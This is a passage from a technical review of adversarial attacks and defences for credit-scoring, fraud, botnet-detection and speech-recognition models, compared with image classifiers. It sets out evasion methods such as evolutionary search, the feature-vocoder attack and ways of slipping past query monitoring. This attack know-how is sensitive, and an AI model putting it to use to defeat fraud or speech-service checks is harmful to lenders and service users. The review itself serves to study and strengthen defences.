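This explains much of the defence's effect, if the distance budget counts the added fields like any others. Changing a single yes/no field adds a distance of 1, five times the LCLD budget, so the attacker must keep all five features on their original sides of the average or move all five across together. The same explanation fits the botnet network, where the defence cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Its 756 fields allow 19 paired features, so moving one feature across its average changes 18 added fields, a distance of 4.24, which exceeds the budget of 4.

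A real fraudster has no such budget. The lender's software would calculate f_e from the application, so an applicant would satisfy the rule without knowing it existed. An intruder who edited the database could calculate it just as easily. The added fields may still help the model detect bad loans, but the reported gain probably overstates the protection.

Simonetto and colleagues' claim that the defence is as effective as retraining is fair for the LCLD network but not for the LCLD forest, where retraining worked far better. Combining the two defences gave the lowest attack success rates on LCLD. For the network, the rate was 77.43% in the main table but 77.23% in the text. The proper comparison is with a network that was only retrained, using the same number of examples, about three times as many as in the first retraining test. MoEvA2 succeeded against that network for 82.00% of loans,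 so adding the new fields lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points.

### Attacking the model throughout training

A stronger form of adversarial training, named after Aleksander Madry, attacks the model throughout training. At each step, the program alters the current batch of records to fool the latest version of the model, then trains the model on them. The model cannot memorise a fixed set of examples, because the examples change as it improves.

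In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues used PGD for these training attacks and then tested the networks with CAA, which combines a gradient attack with evolutionary search. The LCLD results are the percentage of bad loans that each network caught.

| Network | No attack: ordinary training | No attack: adversarial training | CAA: ordinary training | CAA: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
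| RLN | 68.3 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 65.5 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 15.6 | 53.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training made two networks much more robust, barely helped one and made two much worse at detecting bad loans. After this training, CAA evaded RLN with only about 9% of the bad loans that the network caught without an attack, compared with 84% for VIME. The adversarially trained TabNet let through every bad loan even without an attack. STG, the most robust network before adversarial training, lost most of its ability to recognise bad loans, so a lender would have done better to use it without that training.

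These percentages cover only bad loans, so a network could reach 100% by rejecting every applicant. Something like this may have happened on the hospital data, where adversarial training raised TabNet's accuracy on patients who died from 79.7% to 98.4%. Before trusting such a result, a lender needs to know how many good borrowers the model rejects.

A defence that holds against a short search may still fail against a longer one. On the botnet data, the adversarially trained RLN caught 97.1% of the malicious records under CAA's usual 100 generations, compared with 97.3% without an attack. But the undefended RLN also looked safe after 100 generations, and a longer search broke it completely.

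### Changing the examples instead of the model

Tabular foundation models offer another defence. They rely on a *context* of labelled examples, so a lender can replace the examples without changing the model. Djilani and colleagues call this *adversarial in-context learning*.

The program divides the context into five parts. It attacks the records in one part, using the other four as context, and puts the altered records back with their correct labels. It then does the same with the next part, so later attacks use a context that already contains altered records. The cycle repeats up to 20 times. Each attack starts from the genuine record, so the changes don't build up and stay within a distance of 0.3.

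For comparison, Djilani and colleagues also *fine-tuned* the models, adjusting their internal weights with adversarial examples. They tried both defences with examples from CAPGD, which uses only gradients, and from CAA. The table gives the percentage of bad LCLD loans caught under a CAA attack with a budget of 0.5.

| Defence | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Fine-tuning with CAPGD | 12.8 | 4.3 |
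| Fine-tuning with CAA | 12.0 | 20.4 |
| New context from CAPGD | 14.7 | 20.8 |
| New context from CAA | 41.2 | 39.6 |

The new context worked much better when evolutionary search had helped to create it. A defence built only from gradient attacks can seem stronger than it is. On the phishing data, with a context built from the gradient attack CAPGD, TabPFNv2 caught 94.7% of phishing addresses under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, compared with 25.2% under CAA with no defence.

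The defence barely reduced performance on ordinary loans. With the context from CAA, TabPFNv2's AUC on LCLD fell from 0.712 to 0.710. Under attack by CAA, however, the defended model still missed about a third of the bad loans that it caught without an attack. An adversarially trained RLN or TabTransformer caught considerably more bad loans under the same attack. The paper's introduction gives 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG on LCLD, but its own table gives 13.4%, in line with the earlier study.

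### Training on changes that a fraudster could make

All these studies alter the model's input features directly, so some of their altered records could never come from a real application. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) start from the raw transaction instead. They study credit-card fraud, but their method would suit a lender whose model uses calculated fields.

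Suppose a card's payments over the last hour total 1,200 dollars, including the current payment of 100. If the attacker reduces the current payment to 50, the program also reduces the hourly total to 1,150 before passing the transaction to the model. Some effects are harder to calculate, such as those of delaying a payment, which changes which earlier payments fall within the last hour. The program estimates the new totals in that case with a second model.

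Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud specialists and assigned a cost to each kind of change. On a scale where all the largest changes together cost 100, hiding one's location costs 4 and switching to a completely different stolen card costs 49. Their program looks for low-cost changes that fool the fraud model, a set of boosted decision trees, and then trains the model on them. It searches by random trials and by sweeping through the fields in turn, not by evolution.

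Adversarial training prevented a loss of about 30% in performance under moderate attacks, but it lowered performance without an attack by 4 to 7%. Under very aggressive attacks, the undefended model did no better than guessing. Melo and colleagues report that the protection extended to new attacks in the test, but those attacks used the same list of possible changes as the training attacks.

### Filtering and checking speech

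A speech service can process a recording before transcribing it to try to destroy the attacker's noise. The first genetic attack on speech altered only the eight lowest bits of each sample, so a service that discarded those bits would get identical audio from the original and altered clips, although all its audio would become rougher. A *low-pass filter*, which removes high frequencies, would remove most of the noise from an attack that confines it to the 7–8 kHz band. Compression formats such as MP3 discard sounds that people can hardly hear, which may include the attacker's noise.

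Filters that remove noise from audio work best against an attacker who does not expect them. An evolutionary search tests its candidates on the whole service, including the filter. Noise that the filter removes has no effect on the transcript, so the search favours noise that survives. The filter can still help by forcing the attacker to use louder or lower-pitched noise, which listeners notice more easily.

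In a *temporal-dependency check*, the service transcribes the first half of a recording on its own and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two should nearly match. Suppose someone says "please send the money today" and an attacker adds noise that turns the full transcript into "open the front door". The noise may work only when the recogniser processes the whole recording, so the first half alone might still give "please send", and this mismatch would reveal the attack.

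An attacker who knows about the check can add it to the fitness function, rewarding candidates whose first half also gives the right words. This makes the search harder, since each candidate must now produce two correct transcripts. The check would probably be weak against Occam, the attack on commercial services. Occam starts from a voice speaking the command, so the first half of its recording may well produce the first half of the command.

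### Watching for similar queries

Population search is detectable whatever fitness function it uses, because it submits thousands of slightly different versions of one input. A service can store a short numerical summary, or *fingerprint*, of each recent submission and count how many others are close to it. An ordinary customer might upload the same clip two or three times, whereas the Occam attack submits up to 30,000 versions of a five-second recording. A search with 100 candidates per generation would exceed a limit of 50 similar clips in its first generation.

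The same idea suits credit models. A full CoEvA2 run on one request needs about as many queries as the bank's overdraft system normally receives in 15 months. Most of the attack's queries share the same values in 30 immutable fields, so they would be easy to group.

An attacker can avoid detection by spreading the queries over many accounts or by submitting them slowly. Shifting a recording in time or adding unrelated noise might also change its fingerprint. Each of these makes the attack more expensive, slows it down or makes the search less efficient. A service can catch more attacks by lowering its limit, but it then blocks more customers with a good reason to repeat queries.

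Monitoring does not help if the attacker works on a surrogate model and submits only the finished result, or if an insider has copied the model.

### Attacks that sound like ordinary speech

Developers can also use adversarial training, which means training the recogniser on altered recordings paired with their correct transcripts. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of this defence and four ways of processing the input, then designed an attack to get past all eight.

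The attack uses a network called WavLM to convert the speech into *features*, numbers that describe its sounds. It changes these features slightly, rather than adding noise to the recording, and passes them to a *vocoder*, a program that turns features back into sound. The result is a new recording of what appears to be the same voice saying the same words.

The attack follows the gradients of a surrogate model, Whisper small, for 50 steps instead of using evolutionary search, and it never queries the target. It limits the overall change to the features to 10% of their size and penalises jumps between frames and unusual high-frequency energy. It aims for any wrong transcript rather than a specific one.

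The table gives Whisper small's word error rate on English audiobook recordings with and without each defence. VMI-FGSM is a gradient attack designed to transfer between models, and Muting Whisper is the short sound that produces empty transcripts. AudioPure tries to clean the recording with a generative model, while WaveGuard transforms it.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP Vote |
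|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.7–5.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| PGD | 61.1 | 8.1–9.8 | 16.3 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 45.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8 | 30.3–39.1 | 42.0 | 55.4 | 42.4 | 78.3 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 79.5 |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4 | 67.2–71.3 | 68.4 | 57.0 | 70.9 | 78.6 |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the effects of PGD and the muting sound, but added about one error per hundred words on clean speech. It had little effect on the feature-vocoder attack, whose word error rate was on average 36.2 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack. Across other black-box recognisers, including larger and smaller Whisper models, the average difference was 26.6 points.

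The new attack led by much less against some of the input defences. VMI-FGSM came within two points of it under WaveGuard, and Muting Whisper slightly beat it under PVP Vote. The defended recognisers in the table were also versions of Whisper small, the model the attacker had used to prepare the recordings, so the test is easier than "black-box" suggests. On the unmodified Whisper large, the word error rate was 53.0%.

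The altered speech remained clear to people. Ten volunteers could not tell it from the original in 86% of paired clips, and their transcripts had a word error rate of 5.47%. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way.

The study includes no evolutionary attack, so it does not show how well these defences would withstand a search that queries the defended recogniser. It does show that a defence against added noise may not protect against other changes to speech. Evolutionary search can also make such changes, as GATAS does by altering the sounds of words, but it would need a compact description of the speech. WavLM's features contain about 51,000 numbers per second of speech, more than three times as many as the waveform, while GATAS evolves only one weight per speech sound.

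### What lenders can do outside the model

A lender can reduce the number of fields an applicant controls. If it takes income from payroll or tax records instead of the form, a false answer no longer reaches the model. This helps only if the model relies on facts that the lender can verify. The applicant still chooses the amount, term and purpose of the loan, and in earlier tests on Lending Club data, limiting attackers to fields borrowers could influence did not weaken the attack.

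Staff can catch implausible records that the model accepts if they see approved requests as well as the rejected ones that the overdraft bank sent them. Reviewing a random sample of approvals, or those on which the old and retrained forests disagree, would let staff see some of these requests before the bank pays.

Query limits matter most where answers are easy to get. A real application takes effort and leaves a trace, but an online eligibility checker may answer many invented applications in an hour. The lender can cap the number of attempts, return only a decision instead of a probability, and record who within the company runs the scoring model in bulk.

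The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 will require these systems to be robust and to include, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make the model err. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed it to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

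## Are these models more or less robust than image classifiers?

No experiment shows that credit models or speech recognisers are generally more or less robust than image classifiers. Without a defence, all three usually fail under an attack designed for them. Some narrower differences are clearer. Researchers have tested defended image classifiers far more thoroughly than defended credit or speech models, some random forests resist direct search better than comparable neural networks, and it is hard to make a speech recogniser output a specific sentence.

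### Why one number cannot settle it

Studies use different units to limit how much an attacker can change an input. A common limit for CIFAR-10 images is an L∞ distance of 8/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to about 3% of its range. Credit studies mostly use L2 distance, and speech studies often report decibels.

The same L2 budget can allow larger changes to each field of a loan application than to each value in an image. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, includes a CIFAR-10 test with an L2 budget of 0.5, and Simonetto and colleagues used the same budget in their 2024 tests on LCLD. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each of an image's 3,072 values can move by 0.5/√3,072, or 0.9% of its range, while each of a loan's 28 mutable fields can move by 0.5/√28, or 9.4%.

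Converting image and audio perturbations to the same unit does not make them much easier to compare. If the pixels of a picture have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, changing each by 8/255 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 24 dB. Occam, the attack on commercial speech services, averaged 14.37 dB, so its noise had about nine times as much energy relative to the signal. It was not necessarily nine times as noticeable, because eyes and ears work differently and speech can mask noise.

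The tasks also differ in their baseline accuracy. Random guessing is right half the time with two possible answers, a tenth of the time with ten, and almost never with a transcript. Before any attack, the LCLD networks identified 66 to 70% of bad loans, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench labelled 94.78% of pictures correctly. A robust accuracy of 60% would therefore be a drop of 6 to 10 percentage points for the LCLD networks and about 35 for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

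Dividing robust accuracy by the accuracy without an attack gives the share of its accuracy that a model keeps, which partly corrects for this. However, the LCLD figures cover only bad loans, so a network that rejected every applicant would keep 100%, whereas an image classifier cannot score well by always giving the same answer.

### How robust are the best image classifiers?

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of three gradient-based attacks and Square Attack, the black-box method that surpassed GenAttack. In the 2020 ranking, the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 0.00% under both the L∞ and the L2 limit. Under the L∞ limit, a well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 had 44.04%, and the top-ranked model had 65.87%.

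Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives more recent leaders. The last column is the share of accuracy that each keeps under attack.

| Test | Budget | No attack | AutoAttack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 60% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 79% |

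All four top-ranked models use the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after training. It suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their average, since an attacker can exploit these variations. Against a 50-step gradient attack, it modestly raised the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network, from 76.36% to 78.21%, so the network already had most of its robustness. The ranking may be out of date, because its newest model when Bunzel wrote was from 2024.

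Robust image classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ limit, and 8.52 points less accurate on ImageNet. The drop in accuracy was less predictable for the LCLD networks, two of which became almost useless, and slight for the speech recogniser Whisper small.

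A better attack is also less likely to change the image results. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers under a 100-step PGD attack and under AutoAttack. For eleven of them, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points more than PGD did.

Credit-scoring and other tabular models can appear robust under the gradient attack CAPGD but fail under CAA, which adds evolutionary search. The test procedures for images and tables are otherwise closely related, because CAPGD takes its adaptive steps from the research behind AutoAttack.

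### Images, loans and speech compared

The table compares the three kinds of model on measures that are roughly equivalent across them. The year is the study's, except for the image defence, where it is the model's.

| | Images | Credit records | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of genetic search without a defence | 96.5% for a chosen class, CIFAR-10 (2018) | 97.5% against a network and 41.5% against a forest, LCLD (2021) | 87% for a chosen word out of ten; 35% for a chosen two-word phrase (2018) |
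| Queries per input | Median of 804 on CIFAR-10 and 11,081 on ImageNet (2018) | About 10,000 for a full search (2024) | Up to 30,000 on commercial services (2021); average of 5,067 on Whisper tiny (2026) |
| Valid or unnoticed | Every result is a valid picture, but changes can be visible (2019) | Every success obeys the LCLD rules, but nobody tested whether people notice (2021) | Listeners chose the original word for 89% of labels (2018) |
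| Effect of an attack after adversarial training | Accuracy falls from 93.6% to 75.3%, CIFAR-10 (2024) | Bad loans caught fall from 69.5% to 63.0% for RLN and from 65.5% to 10.4% for VIME (2024) | Word error rate rises from about 6% to 8–10% under PGD and 67–71% under the feature-vocoder attack (2026) |
| Transfer from another model | – | A forest catches 6.5% of bad loans altered to fool a network, instead of 64.6% (2025) | Whisper large has a word error rate of 53.0% on recordings made to fool Whisper small (2026) |

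The last row has no image figure because GenAttack and AutoAttack work on the target model itself.

The similar results for image classifiers and credit networks in the first row may not mean that they are equally robust, because the attacks on them differed. GenAttack, the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, had to reach one chosen class out of ten, while a credit model has only one wrong answer. The attacks also had different limits on how much they could change the input and how long they could search.

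The query counts are no better for ranking the models. GenAttack's medians cover only successful attacks, while the credit figure is the full query budget, which the search uses up even if it finds a valid example early. The study of Random Logit Scaling reported in 2026 that newer black-box attacks on images can need only dozens of queries. The gap between dozens and thousands may therefore reflect how much work has gone into image attacks.

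The most informative comparison is between models that have had adversarial training. The best-defended image classifiers keep about 80% of their accuracy under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the credit-scoring dataset LCLD, RLN keeps 91% and VIME only 16%. So by this measure a credit network can be as robust as the best image classifiers, but adversarial training may also leave it almost unprotected.

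### Do rules protect tabular models?

Domain constraints stop attacks designed for images, as plain PGD's failure on LCLD showed. They gave little protection against CAA, which accounts for the constraints and broke several LCLD networks almost completely. But two of the five botnet networks still resisted attack after 1,000 generations of search.

If rules protect a model, datasets with more rules should be harder to attack. The 2024 results seem to fit this at first. The last column, calculated from the results of Simonetto and colleagues, gives the average share of their accuracy that the five networks kept under CAA with its usual 100 generations.

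| Data | Relations between fields | Fields | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 10 | 47 | 19% |
| Phishing | 14 | 63 | 30% |
| Hospital | 30 | 186 | 60% |
| Botnet | 360 | 756 | 68% |

The datasets with more rules also have more fields, so the table cannot separate the two effects. The pattern also disappears with a longer search. After 1,000 generations, the botnet networks kept only 40% of their accuracy on average, while the longer search made no difference on the hospital data.

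Differences between the five botnet networks are another reason for doubt, because the relations alone cannot explain them. The same 360 relations applied to every network, yet after 100 generations TabNet detected no malicious records and STG had lost none of its accuracy.

A tight distance limit does not fully explain why some botnet-detection networks resisted the attack either. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 5 left STG's robust accuracy at 95.3% and reduced TabTransformer's only from 95.3% to 86.5%. But Simonetto and colleagues varied the distance limit and the number of generations separately, so these tests used the short search. A long search with a large limit might still break both networks.

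The 2021 results also give a rough idea of how much the rules hinder an attacker who knows them. For each model, Simonetto and colleagues report how often MoEvA2 changed the model's answer, and how often it did so with a valid record. The difference was 60.7 percentage points for the malware forest, 20.3 for the LCLD forest, 2.4 for the LCLD network, 2.2 for the botnet forest and 0.2 for the phishing forest. The malware data has only seven relations and the botnet data has 360, so the content of the rules may matter more than their number. These differences also include the effect of the distance limit, so they may overstate the effect of the rules.

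The closest thing to a direct test is constraint augmentation, the defence that adds new fields and rules. MoEvA2's success rate fell against most models with this defence, but rose slightly on the botnet forest, from 5.41% to 6.63%. The added fields probably also used up some of the distance budget, so this defence doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. A cleaner experiment would attack one model repeatedly, turning on a few more rules each time and keeping the fields and budget fixed.

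### Are random forests harder to fool than networks?

Direct evolutionary search succeeded much less often against random forests than against neural networks in both of the paired tests from 2021. In the LCLD test by Simonetto and colleagues, the two models had the same AUC and the attack had the same rules and distance budget for each, but MoEvA2 succeeded less than half as often against the forest. On the botnet data, where both models had an AUC of about 0.99, the success rates were 5.41% for the forest and 100% for the network.

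A search can miss adversarial examples that exist. In transfer tests in 2025, Djilani and colleagues found adversarial versions of many loans that direct search on the LCLD forest had missed.

Not every tree-based model has this advantage, so choosing trees over networks is not in itself a defence. In the same study, XGBoost kept only 15% of its accuracy under CAA, compared with 43% for the forest and 80% for the neural network STG.

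Adversarial retraining can also reverse which model is more robust. After retraining on the botnet data, MoEvA2 succeeded for 0.8% of records against the network and 4.67% against the forest. On LCLD, the forest remained much more robust than the network.

The attack on the bank's overdraft model succeeded far less often than GenAttack did on CIFAR-10. This doesn't show that credit scoring is safer than image recognition, because the bank used a forest and the image researchers used a neural network, as nearly all image classifiers are. The bank study also counted only large overdrafts as full successes.

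### Are speech recognisers harder to attack from outside?

How robust speech recognisers are compared with image classifiers depends on whether the attacker wants a particular sentence transcribed or will accept any error. An attacker without access to a recogniser's internals must either query it or prepare the recording on a surrogate model.

Adversarial recordings made using a surrogate model often have little effect on another recogniser. The sounds that Wong and Shen made to silence one version of Whisper did not work on another, and the transfer attacks in *Hearing the Unspoken* barely raised Whisper small's word error rate. Liao and colleagues suggest that noise added to individual audio samples can fit the surrogate's gradients too closely and so fail on other models.

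The feature-vocoder attack, which changes the sounds of the speech instead of adding noise, transferred much better. The recordings were generated using gradients from Whisper small, and the figures are for recognisers without a defence.

| Recogniser | Relation to the surrogate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | Same model | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | Same family, larger | 53.0% |
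| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Different design | 42.1% |
| HuBERT | Different design | 39.8% |

The attack weakened as the target differed more from the surrogate, but still caused many errors. Most of the older attacks that Liao and colleagues tried barely affected Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT. A low-pass filter, meant as a defence, raised Wav2Vec 2.0's word error rate on the new recordings from 42.1% to 48.2%.

Attacks can therefore transfer well between speech recognisers, at least when the attacker accepts any mistake. Making a second recogniser output a chosen sentence is harder, because it has to produce several of the attacker's words in a row. Still, voice assistants carried out about half of the commands that Zheng and colleagues had blended into music using a surrogate model.

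The difference in goals also complicates the comparison with credit models. When a second credit model misclassifies an altered application, the error is always the one the attacker wanted, because the model can only approve or reject. An altered recording, however, can cause a dozen errors in a second speech recogniser without producing the intended command. This may be partly why attacks seem to transfer more easily between credit models.

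### What might explain the differences?

Having fewer input values may make a model easier to attack in one way and harder in another. A search over 28 loan fields has fewer possibilities to explore than one over 16,000 audio samples. But with more values, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the model's output. Suppose a model adds its inputs, each multiplied by 0.1, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, the change can move the total by 2.77. Over 28 loan fields, it can move the total by only 0.26, even though each field changes about ten times as much as each pixel value.

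Researchers have tested how the number of values an attacker can vary affects attacks within each domain, but not across domains. GenAttack needed about a ninth as many queries when it evolved a coarse grid instead of separate pixels. For Whisper tiny, searching over one weight per speech sound kept the audio far clearer than searching over the waveform. Zeng and colleagues found that restricting the attacker to fewer fields greatly weakened an attack on card-payment data but not one on Lending Club loans. The effect evidently depends on which fields the attacker can still change and how much the model relies on them.

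Another possible cause is the *decision margin*, the distance between a model's score and the threshold at which its answer changes. The LCLD models predict default only moderately well, so they may score many bad loans just above the threshold, where a small change is enough to flip the answer. The LCLD experiments did not test this, but a researcher could group the loans by original score and compare the attack's success rates across groups. High accuracy does not guarantee a safe margin. All five botnet networks caught more than 95% of malicious records before the attack, and some still failed completely under it.

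Forests may be harder to search because their scores stay flat until a field crosses a threshold. This could explain why transfer attacks work well, since they do not use the forest's scores during the search. But transfer attacks could also work well for other reasons, such as a better starting point. To test the explanation, a researcher could train a smooth network to imitate the forest's scores, run the same search on both models, and check every result on the forest.

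Feature extraction in speech models discards much of the detail in a recording and may discard some of the attacker's noise with it. Early experiments with genetic attacks on speech did not isolate this effect. It may not protect against evolutionary attacks, since JPEG compression of images stopped a gradient-estimating attack but not GenAttack, which is evolutionary.

Sequence decoding is a more convincing explanation for why it is hard to make a recogniser output a sentence the attacker has chosen, because the whole text has to be right and most failed candidates give the attacker little guidance. Success fell from 87% with single words to 35% with two-word phrases, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two experiments used different recognisers and different noise limits. A direct test would attack one recogniser with the same target words in two settings, first with its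 output restricted to a short list and then with free transcription.

An attacker can make larger changes to an input when people are less likely to notice them. Several speech studies have tested whether listeners notice the changes. In the latest, by Liao and colleagues, volunteers who heard only the altered clips found no significant distortion in 92% of them. For credit records, Simonetto and colleagues point out that earlier proposals for measuring imperceptibility had not been checked against human judgement. There is therefore no evidence that changing a loan record by an L2 distance of 0.5 is as hard to notice as the changes made to pictures or speech.

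### A fair experiment

A fair comparison would start with similar tasks. The image classifier could distinguish two kinds of object, the speech recogniser two words, and the credit model good and bad loans, so that guessing would be right half the time for each. The researchers would train both a forest and a network for each task, to separate the effect of the model from that of the input. They would attack inputs from both classes that the models classify correctly with similar confidence.

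In each domain, the attacker would see the model's probability in the first round and only its answer in the second. If the attacker knows the loan rules, an attacker on the speech recogniser would need equivalent knowledge, such as the audio format it uses. Selection and survival could work identically in all three domains, but mutation would have to differ because, as Dong and colleagues note, the operators that create new candidates have to suit the kind of object. The experiment should therefore include several attacks for each domain and count an input as safe only if all of them fail.

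Each attack could have 10,000 queries per input, including any used to build a surrogate. The researchers would report success after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, because a single final figure wouldn't show how quickly a model fails. They should also run a much longer search on a sample of the inputs that survive, because some of the botnet networks failed only under a longer search.

The limit on the size of the change is the hardest part to make equal. Liao and colleagues faced a similar problem within speech, because the size of added noise cannot be compared with the size of a change to speech features. They gave the iterative attacks the same number of steps and rejected any settings that produced audio scoring below 2.5 on any of three automatic measures of speech quality. They then chose the remaining setting that worked best against the surrogate, without looking at results on the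 target.

However, attacks that meet a minimum quality can still differ in how noticeable they are. Unaltered speech scored between 3.07 and 3.76 on those measures and the paper's own attack scored between 2.95 and 3.59, so another attack could sound clearly worse than the paper's and still meet the minimum.

A cross-domain experiment could use people to set comparable limits on how much an attack may change an input. Ordinary viewers and listeners would judge pictures and recordings, and loan officers would judge applications. Each person would see or hear one item at a time, half of them altered, and say whether it had been changed. The limit in each domain would be the largest change at which people answer correctly no more than, say, 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers would also have to check that the correct label stays the same. This is easy for a picture but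 not for a loan, so the attacker should misstate facts about the applicant without altering the loan itself.

A second version could limit the attacker's costs instead of how noticeable the changes are, as Kireev and colleagues propose for tabular data. It might cap spending on queries, equipment, false documents and real changes to an account at a tenth of the expected gain. The two versions could rank the models differently, because a false income that no loan officer would notice may still require an expensive forged payslip.
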